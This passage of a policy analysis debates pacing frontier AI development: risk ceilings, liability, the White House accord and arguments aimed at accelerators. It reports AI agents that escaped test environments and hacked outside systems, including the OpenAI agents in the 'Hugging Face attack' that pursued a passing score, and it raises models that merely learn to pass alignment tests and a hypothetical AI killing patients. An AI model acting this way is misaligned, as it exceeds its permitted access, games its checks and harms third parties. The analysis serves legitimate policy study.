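The figure probably comes from the scenario behind the 18-month row. In the group's example, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. The chance of an AI takeover would be 75% at that speed, and regulation could reduce it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% risk per month for 18 months would also produce a total of about 40%. The table treats the risks as independent, so it overstates the total if the same hidden flaw threatens all three companies.

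These numbers are illustrations, and the group admits that a ceiling of 1% a month is enormously high. The Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the harm would be incomparably worse than a plane crash. To hold three companies to a combined risk of 1% a year, the government would have to limit each to about 0.03% a month. The group chose a looser figure because it thinks even 1% a month might be very hard to achieve during an intelligence explosion. An assessor would then want to see plans for events such as a training run producing a much more capable model than expected.

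### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Aviation regulators can check their risk estimates against millions of flights, but nobody can do this for existential risk. If the true risk is 1% a month, there is an 89% chance that a year will pass without catastrophe, and if it is 0.1% a month, the chance is 99%. If one assessor estimated 1% and another 0.1%, a year without catastrophe would therefore give the government almost no evidence about which was right.

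Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, warns that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. No settled method measures whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She wants companies to publish much more of their evidence so that outside researchers can develop standards.

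The closest existing example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project points out that the report contains no numerical estimate of risk. Such estimates would be easier to test for smaller harms, such as the chance that agents will break into an outside company in the next six months, because these events happen often enough to compare estimates with outcomes. The group would like ceilings on risk at several levels of severity. A good record on small harms would be some reason to trust an assessor on large ones, but not a strong one, because a model that can take over a country may fail in ways that weaker models never did.

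Whether a company met a legal ceiling would also depend heavily on how the government combined the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 5%. Their simple average is 2%, twice the example ceiling of 1%. If the government gave the most pessimistic assessor only a tenth of the weight and split the rest equally, the average would be 0.95% and the company could continue. Companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over the weights and the choice of assessors. The group accepts that this lobbying could make the ceiling worse than a cruder rule that is harder to influence.

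### Who decides that a company may continue

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had far more information than an ordinary regulator, and it published the review in November, when Anthropic was already using newer models.

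Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei largely accepts the argument against self-regulation. He wrote in November that even if most companies behaved safely, one that didn't could put the public at risk.

Outside evaluation is only a partial safeguard if companies can hire the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's June framework would have rated evaluators and assigned them to companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that companies choose accredited verifiers but also receive audits assigned by the government. Companies would also report to the government every quarter on how far they had automated their own research. Assigning evaluators removes much of the pressure on them to please the companies they evaluate,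 but it does not increase the number of qualified evaluators. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

A law would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. If a company had to stop unless it could rule out having crossed a threshold, METR's doubt in July would have been enough to stop Anthropic, even though both organisations thought the risk was low. If the government had to prove that the company had crossed it, Anthropic could have continued while the two sides argued.

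## The case for safety work instead of a slowdown

Many opponents of a coordinated slowdown would let companies decide when to continue. They include David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers; Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They object to competitors agreeing to slow down together or a government forcing them to, but not to a company slowing down by its own choice. They think companies should develop AI as fast as they safely can and fix what goes wrong.

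### Incidents as engineering failures

Huang regards AI safety as mainly an engineering problem (dpa-AFX, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge*, 2026). At a Salesforce conference in September, he argued that AI is only hardware and software, which people build and control under existing laws (Сизов, *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ*, 2026).

The Hugging Face attack fits this account fairly well. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that none of its models had solved, left them a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and failed to act on the warning signs its staff saw in May. These faults have ordinary remedies. OpenAI could check that tasks are solvable, close the connections, and send alarms to someone with the authority to stop a test, all without slowing the training of its next model.

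Nvidia sells remedies of this kind. In an August interview with CNBC, summarised in SmokingJoe's forum post *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang promoted OpenShell, an open-source containment system, and Sentry, a chip that monitors agents. Both control what an agent can access while it works. He compared them to a web browser, which lets people open a page without giving the page control of their computer. If containment worked perfectly, what an agent was trying to do would matter much less.

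But test environments are contained by software, and the best models are now very good at finding flaws in software. That is why Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, doubts that better test environments will be enough for long. Other companies besides OpenAI have had this problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. The three companies may have made the same fixable mistake, or capable agents may tend to find whatever mistakes exist. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

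### The cost of delay, and learning by building

Amodei is a credible source on the harm of delay because he supports pacing anyway. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

A slowdown could cause huge losses. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million annual deaths, reaching that point a year later would mean six million more deaths. If AI added one percentage point a year to growth in a $100 trillion economy, a year's delay would leave output about $1 trillion a year lower from then on.

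These estimates assume that slowing the frontier by a year delays the benefits by a year. The delay could be shorter, since hospitals and businesses have not yet made full use of existing models, and most pacing proposals would let them keep using those models. It could be longer if a slowdown discouraged investment. Either way, someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible has little reason to accept the delay. Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

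The other argument for continuing is that developers learn about safety by building capable models and seeing how they fail. Amodei rejects a 2023 pause because researchers could learn too little from the models of that time. Someone who wants fast progress can extend his argument by saying that researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's.

If that always holds, though, there is never a good time to slow down, even when the next model is too dangerous to study. So the argument depends on whether current models already have the faults that researchers need to understand. Amodei thinks they do and calls them an almost endless "gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers have plenty to study before anyone builds a stronger model.

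### Sacks's argument for product liability

Sacks answered Amodei's September essay within days. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so if superintelligence worries them, they can simply agree not to build it. But he rejected what he saw as their conditions for slowing down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability.

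Sacks thinks AI companies are already disciplined by market pressure and by product liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm their defective products cause. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, reported by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called safety a basic duty that companies should not trade for exemptions from antitrust law or liability. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil and even criminal cases. He also described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic and told the two companies to focus on their products rather than on the rules that govern them.

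Sacks supports some regulatory standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. He has questioned whether METR is. He would not have the government decide when a model may be trained or released.

An approval process can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. If a model causes harm after the government has approved it, the developer can argue in court that it followed the law. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and tests that approval requires, and startups may not be able to. Under a liability system, no official has to predict what a model will do, and each company can choose the cheapest way to make its products safe. Amodei's November principles partly answer the objection about approval as a legal defense, because a careless company would remain liable even if it had complied with the federal rules.

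The antitrust objection is harder to dismiss, because an agreement among the leading companies to hold back their products could also be a way to limit competition. The Trump administration has called large AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lawsuit already accuses four companies of making an illegal agreement (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

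Constantin reports that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. A victim will have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This should give developers more reason to test their products, although it will take years of court cases to find out how much.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that is larger than it can pay for. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 2% chance of causing $300 billion in damage, and the company could pay at most $60 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $6 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $1.2 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth it for the public, but the company would lose $1.8 billion by adopting it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers would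 need estimates of risk that nobody can yet make reliably. Criminal penalties would also help, since executives can go to prison even if their company has no money left, but prosecutors would generally have to prove more than a bad outcome.

Near misses also create little liability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so they were not a product anyone had bought. Hugging Face might sue on other grounds, but its direct losses were modest, and compensation for them would not reflect the greater harm that stronger agents could cause in a similar attack.

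### What Nvidia and Meta said

Huang relies on the market even more than Sacks does. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations." He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Сизов quotes him as saying that a company should move as fast as possible but pause if it feels out of control or doubts that a product will be safe. In TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should* (2026), he says a lab that cannot control its systems should shut down. This standard is stricter than those in most pacing proposals, but because Huang wants no new laws, the lab would usually have to apply it to itself.

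"People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September, as quoted by Kitson (2026) in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. He thinks trust and alignment are fast becoming the most important differences between models, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, according to 澎湃新闻's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026). He also points to the significant liability labs face if their models cause harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its competitors to do the same. Later in the month he again said that companies could pause on their own and that demand would push them towards safety, as reported in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

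Zuckerberg does agree with parts of Amodei's plan. He calls outside evaluators good practice and wants a larger and more varied group of them. He also says that using the significant majority of compute to serve people, instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, is one of the best ways to develop AI safely. The AI Futures Project's compute shares would require almost the same thing by law, whereas Meta could change how it uses its compute.

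The weak point in the argument from demand is that customers mostly care about what an agent does for them. They will notice if it ignores their instructions, but they are less likely to notice, or perhaps to mind, if it finishes the job by breaking into someone else's computer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack pursued a passing score very persistently, and a less extreme version of that persistence might sell well. Сизов raises the simpler problem that even companies with the best intentions ship faulty software.

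Zuckerberg has a separate argument about power. In an August essay, he wrote that people and institutions with competing interests check and balance one another, and that the best path is to give everyone superintelligence. A few companies jointly controlling the speed of AI would weaken that balance. Some of Amodei's sympathisers share this concern. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but wrote, in a post Huamani quotes, that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". The AI company Cohere also objected to the leading labs setting joint safety standards (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*).

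Competition between the owners of AI systems can restrain the owners, but it does less about a flaw that all the systems share. If ten rival companies each have agents that will break rules to reach a goal, spreading power among the companies does not make the agents safer. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) also points out that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute, which makes it an odd advocate of decentralisation. Nvidia makes its money selling chips to AI developers, so it has an obvious interest in fast progress. Anthropic also has commercial interests in the debate, and neither company's interests show whether its arguments are right.

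### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration turned much of this position into an agreement. Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The title uses Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

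1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they find. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes this team as "empowered".
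3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of reviewers, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord says laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements, has no penalties, and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI or how capable their models become. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

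The four layers could still prevent some incidents. An internal team responsible for following up warnings, and a board committee that expected to hear about them, might have acted on what OpenAI's staff saw in May. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord gives such warnings another route to the top of the company but doesn't specify what happens if the company's leaders ignore them.

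Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed stronger oversight that would still leave daily decisions out of the government's hands. Huamani reports that he wants a standards body, probably with industry funding, to test frontier models for national security risks. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf but can fine them and bar them from the business. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking supervision works because it is backed by serious government penalties.

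Supporters and opponents of pacing saw the accord differently. Basu reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Yank-Jacobs, who calls the accord toothless, says Zuckerberg wrote it. Amodei later cited it as support for outside evaluators across the industry. Both sides can reasonably use the accord, since someone who wants binding rules can write the same four layers into a law and add consequences for failing them.

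### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic's own strategy long relied on companies improving safety without a law or a limit on how fast they develop AI. In what Amodei calls the "race to the top", one company shows that a safety practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and a good reputation leads the others to copy it.

For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which rivals can use, and analyses of risk, which help the public judge the whole industry. This account has some recent support. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, although it later agreed to narrower access.

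The strategy works best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company gives evaluators access, but not how carefully it reads the records of its internal agents. The strategy also works better for a company in the lead, which has more influence over the others. Amodei admits, however, that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

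By September he no longer thought the strategy was enough, in large part because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors. He wrote that companies needed to pace capabilities as well as invest in preventing harm, so that prevention had time to keep up. Good practices spread through hiring, publication and imitation, which can take months or years. That may be fast enough when a new generation of models takes years, but not when it takes a few months.

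Competition can also discourage safety work. Suppose two equally skilled companies need four months to build each generation of models, and one spends another two months on each for testing and repairs. After a year, the careful company has finished two generations and its rival three. If customers mainly buy the most capable model, the careful company will face pressure to cut the two months. Yank-Jacobs worries that Meta can now exert this pressure, since its Muse Wonder model is among the most capable. According to 澎湃新闻, Sam Altman has said that safety and monitoring should take priority over new features, but he conceded that people have reason to fear competition will prevent this.

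Financial incentives add to the pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. OpenAI postponed its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

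Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. If alignment needs a discovery that nobody has made, careful companies could follow every known practice and still fail. In that case, neither a race to the top nor a short slowdown would be enough.

### Substitute or complement

Safety work is a substitute for pacing if more of it can make a slowdown unnecessary. A company could then develop models at full speed and spend whatever it took to have safeguards ready in time. Safety work is a complement to pacing if even a very large effort needs extra time to succeed, and the extra time is valuable mainly because people use it for safety work.

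Which of these is true depends partly on how much of the work people can do in parallel. Ten teams can search for ten kinds of flaw at once. But a team studying how a model behaves over three months of use has to wait three months, and a team that corrects a flaw has to retrain the model before checking the result. Training experienced evaluators also takes time, however much funding is available.

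Suppose a set of safeguards needs six months of steps that have to happen one after another, plus 12 months of work that *n* teams can divide among themselves. The safeguards will be ready after 6 + 12/*n* months. This table uses invented numbers to show how long a company would have to delay a dangerous model, depending on when the model would otherwise arrive.

| Safety teams | Months until safeguards are ready | Delay needed if the model is due in 9 months | Delay needed if the model is due in 5 months |
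|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 12 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 9 | None | 4 months |
| 12 | 7 | None | 2 months |
| Unlimited | 6 | None | 1 month |

If the model is due in nine months, four teams make a delay unnecessary, so safety work can substitute for it. If the model is due in five months, extra teams greatly shorten the delay but cannot eliminate it. With no teams, the safeguards are never ready, however long the company waits.

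People who favour fast progress can reply that AI will shorten the six months too, by designing experiments and checking results faster than people can. This is probably their best answer to the claim that money cannot buy time. But the same systems would also speed up capabilities research, and the dangerous model might arrive in three months instead of five. The outcome depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Capabilities research has an advantage because developers can often measure success quickly, while a safety researcher may not know whether a model is well behaved or has merely learned to pass the test.

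The distinction between safety work and a slowdown is less sharp at a company that acts on its own test results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment tests, so its safety work slowed it down. According to Huamani, Altman, who supports pacing, says that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have "significant costs" and will make progress slower than it could be. Sacks, Huang and Zuckerberg would accept this kind of delay as long as the company chose it. Voluntary delays can replace mandatory pacing only if companies keep choosing them when a rival is about to overtake them.

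## The argument that incidents bring the regulation accelerators oppose

One argument for slowing AI development is aimed at accelerators, the people and groups who want it to go fast with few legal restrictions. The argument is that if accidents turn the public against AI, governments may impose the harsh limits that accelerators most want to avoid, so accelerators should accept some restraint now to protect later progress. This argument doesn't require believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most other arguments for slowing down do, so they have little force for someone like Jensen Huang, who says the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero.

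The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Faster development produces more incidents that the public can see. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes unauthorised or harmful effects, or nearly does.
2. Incidents move voters and lawmakers to demand restrictions.
3. Rules that lawmakers write in alarm are blunter than rules they prepare in advance, and do more damage to progress.
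4. Restraint makes incidents rarer.
5. Accelerators therefore have a reason of their own to accept restraint.

The fourth premise requires more assumptions than the first. Suppose each generation of models causes two serious incidents, however long it takes to build. A company that builds two generations a year will have four incidents a year, and one that builds a single generation will have two. But by the tenth generation, each company will have had 20. Restraint lowers the total only if developers use the extra time to make each generation safer. Even if they don't, restraint might help politically, because lawmakers may react more strongly to several incidents in one year than to the same number spread over two years.

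The conclusion also requires that restraint costs accelerators less than the regulation it prevents.

### Three versions of the argument

Leicht writes that pacing could be "decent 'accelerationist' policy". He thinks the worst case for a techno-optimist is a crackdown that comes close to nationalisation or lets security officials decide who may build and use AI. He thinks this is most likely if AI advances so fast that policymakers take it away from Silicon Valley. If they have no better mechanism ready, they might shut down a laboratory or two, ban the release of new models, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is forbidden. He doubts that fear of China would stop them, because he thinks America's lead is large enough for Congress or the White House to act alone.

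In Leicht's version, speed itself can frighten people, even without an accident. Juan Londono, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug" after seeing how well new models could find and exploit software flaws. Better safeguards can prevent an accident, but they do less to prevent alarm at a sudden jump in capability. An accelerator who accepts Leicht's version therefore has a reason to slow down as well as to invest in safety.

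The Institute for Progress (IFP) draws a more modest conclusion, that the government should work out in advance when a slowdown would be justified and how to carry it out. IFP does not think automated AI research justifies one yet. It gives two reasons to prepare now, the direct dangers of automated research and political backlash. Its example of a poorly reasoned reaction is a broad ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also block other uses of the new computing power. Accelerators should find IFP's proposal easier to accept than Leicht's version, because preparing a mechanism would barely slow AI development.

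*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a 2025 April Fool's post on the web forum LessWrong, made the version of this argument with the most explicit historical analogy. It proposed that two opposed movements adopt each other's tactics. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development, and effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wants AI to advance rapidly. The post compared AI with nuclear power, which is statistically safer than fossil fuels but has stagnated for decades, and blamed the stagnation on the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It argued that an accelerator who looked beyond the next financial quarter would therefore accept safety measures immediately, and that PauseAI should stop preventing small disasters, since only a disaster would turn the public against AI.

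The author, a member of PauseAI, took most of this back in a follow-up, *Explaining the Joke*, but agreed that the original had "enough grains of truth" to deserve a serious answer.

The nuclear analogy is imperfect even if its history is right. Countries that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas instead. Advanced AI may have no close substitute, so a ban would mean giving up more and might be harder to sustain. The three accidents also happened at civilian power stations, while AI has military uses that a government might exempt from its own rules. Bostrom lists such an exemption among the ways a pause could backfire, because work would move from companies to the military and become less open to democratic oversight. For an accelerator who wants everyone to have powerful AI, that could be worse than a slowdown that applied to everybody.

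### When restraint pays for an accelerator

Suppose an accelerator cares only about how many months of progress AI loses. Pacing costs *d* months for certain. A crackdown would cost *D* months, and its chance is *p* at full speed and *q* with pacing. The expected loss is *p* × *D* months at full speed and *d* + *q* × *D* months with pacing. Pacing is therefore the better choice when:

*p* − *q* > *d* / *D*

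If pacing delays development by six months and a crackdown would delay it by 60, pacing has to cut the chance of a crackdown by more than 10 percentage points to reduce the expected delay. For example, if it cuts the chance from 30% to 15%, the expected delay falls from 18 months to 15 (6 from pacing and 9 from the remaining risk of a crackdown). If it only cuts the chance to 25%, the expected delay rises to 21 months, and the accelerator would do better at full speed.

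This table gives the break-even reduction, in percentage points, for other assumptions.

| Cost of pacing | Crackdown costs 12 months | Crackdown costs 24 months | Crackdown costs 60 months | Crackdown costs 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 months | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The bottom row roughly fits the 15% compute cap that Larsen and Dean proposed, which they expect to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. To justify that cap on these grounds alone, an accelerator would have to fear a very long crackdown and expect the cap to make such a crackdown much less likely.

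The initial chance of a crackdown also matters, because it limits how much pacing can reduce that chance. If pacing delays development by six months and a crackdown delays it by 60, someone who puts the chance of a crackdown at 8% should reject pacing even if it would eliminate that chance. At 20%, pacing would have to reduce the chance by at least half to be worthwhile, and at 40%, by at least a quarter. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these chances, so the calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

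### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation understates the value of restraint because it leaves out two benefits. The first is preventing the incidents, which would help accelerators too, since a serious cyberattack would harm them along with everyone else. The second is any safety research done during the extra months.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In June 2026 David Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the United States slowed by six months and China did not, most or all of that lead would disappear. A five-year American crackdown would also lose the lead, but it might never happen. An accelerator who cares mainly about staying ahead could therefore prefer to risk a crackdown than accept the slowdown.

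Accelerators may also expect AI to reach its most valuable capabilities before lawmakers can react. A crackdown would then come too late to set back their goals much, and the case for restraint would be weaker.

The calculation also treats accelerators as a single decision-maker. Suppose five similar companies could together cut the chance of a 60-month crackdown by 20 percentage points if each gave up six months. Each company would gain 12 months on average and lose six. But if each contributes equally to the reduction, a company that slows down alone cuts the chance by only four points, so it gains 2.4 months on average and still loses six. The argument can therefore persuade accelerators as a group without giving any single company enough reason to slow down, unless a rule binds all of them.

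### Restrictions that outlast their purpose

The formula assumes that pacing ends on time. Many accelerators doubt this, because a regulator may find it easier to keep a restriction than to take responsibility for lifting it. Bostrom, who does not oppose every pause, warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

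Bostrom suggests that a delay could become endless because people often give far more weight to an immediate downside than to a distant one. When the date for launching an advanced AI arrives, they may think "not today", and then think the same on every later date. Even without this bias, the people in charge may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they would have less to lose by waiting than those who need a cure soon. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if a single developer is dominant or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

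If there is a 5% chance that pacing turns into a restriction as long as the crackdown would have been, pacing has to cut the chance of a crackdown by 15 percentage points instead of 10. If the chance is 20%, pacing has to cut it by 30 points, and few accelerators would believe that it could.

But the same paper gives accelerators a reason to prefer early rules. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if it comes from practical decisions by experts than from a broad political movement against AI that stigmatises superintelligence itself. A crackdown after a disaster would probably come from such a movement. He also finds a delay by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. The leader is now only a few months ahead, so such a delay would have to be short.

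The objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a rule with an expiry date. It still has some force against an expiring rule, because lawmakers can renew it.

### Whether conceding the risk invites more rules

Londono thinks accelerators would lose by giving way. He argues that models will keep getting more powerful and bring new risks, so a government that abandons its light-touch approach now will probably adopt even harsher rules when the next models arrive. He would rely on the government's existing voluntary guidelines and model testing. If he is right, early restraint makes a crackdown more likely, because it sets a precedent for responding to better models with new restrictions.

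Some accelerators prefer to resist the alarm directly. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) examines a much more aggressive campaign on Twitter, which followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that had drawn enormous public attention to AI risk. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, from calling effective altruism (a movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult" to arguing that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary. Much of the material came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, but commentators with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily.

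Leicht doubts that intimidating politicians will work for long. The industry-backed group Leading the Future attacked the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. *Failing the Future* reports that resistance to these attacks brought Bores more support and donations. Leicht concedes that Bores might still lose, but he argues that a group that wants politicians to fear regulating AI needs clear victories, and people could argue endlessly about what decided this race. Moderates might even conclude that fighting accelerators attracts money and attention.

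Accelerators may also have less to bargain with later. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht expects them to find the push for regulation harder to resist as the coalition against blanket deregulation grows. He is writing about preemption, a federal law that would override state AI rules. If he is right, accelerators would get better terms by accepting a limited rule now than by fighting every rule until they lose.

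Londono and Leicht disagree about whether an early rule satisfies the public's demand for action or encourages the public to demand more. The answer may depend on the rule. A company that promises to accept outside evaluators can keep that promise as models improve, but the argument over banning one level of capability is likely to recur at every higher level.

### Whether incumbents gain

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Sacks warned that he would see any demand by Anthropic and OpenAI for special rules as "just another bid for regulatory capture". Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, quotes the remark and expands on the charge in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's model, Claude, reached this conclusion and drafted almost the whole column.

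The column compares AI companies to the airlines, whose federal regulator approved no new major carriers in 40 years. Liability grows with the harm a product can do, whereas audits are a fixed cost. For example, $20 million in compliance costs would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The column also points out that investors in Anthropic fund groups that campaign for AI regulation, and predicts that experts from those groups would advise the new regulator.

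If this is right, the argument for restraint is wrong about who benefits. The largest companies would give up a few months and gain protection from competitors. Smaller accelerators would bear more of the burden, and the industry might move more slowly long after the original danger had passed. Captured rules are not always permanent, since Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, but that took four decades, which would be a very long time in AI.

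Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered a similar objection in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He wrote that people who want regulation to prevent extinction already know that it often stifles progress and that industries sometimes capture it, but they support it anyway because they think the danger is worse. That reply works only for people who share his view of the danger, and the argument here is meant to persuade people who don't.

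A better reply for accelerators is that a crackdown could be captured too. If officials decided in an emergency which companies might keep building AI, the largest companies would have the lawyers and contacts to influence them. To avoid this, IFP proposes that new measures not create an apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. Erickson's column warns that a federal approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic because startups could not clear the threshold. But if the rule applied only above a certain size, startups below it would be exempt until they grew. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to choose the kind of restraint carefully, but it does not show that accelerators would be better off with none.

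### The incentive to hide incidents

Safety advocates have different reasons to be wary of the argument. A company that fears regulation can reduce the number of visible incidents by preventing them or by hiding them, and hiding them may be much cheaper. If ten incidents would otherwise happen and outsiders would learn about five, preventing half of the ten has roughly the same political effect as hiding half of the five, because outsiders learn about two or three either way.

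In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, describes how an incident could stay hidden even if nobody organises a cover-up at the start. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. Each hospital investigates separately. One blames a power failure, another a bad firmware update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and a powerful AI industry may suppress the finding.

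Existing law lets companies conceal some incidents. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's main frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, but an incident confined to one company would have no outside victim to disclose it.

Mandatory reporting is the obvious remedy. IFP supports the reporting requirements in several bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models they use only internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover internal models, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who disclose dangers.

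These rules complicate the accelerators' argument, however, because reporting makes more incidents visible, which should increase pressure for a crackdown if the second premise is right. Confidential reports to the government would reduce that pressure, but the public would then have to rely on officials to act. An accelerator who thinks long term might still accept disclosure, because a scandal over a concealed incident would probably do more political damage than the incident itself.

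### Small incidents as warnings

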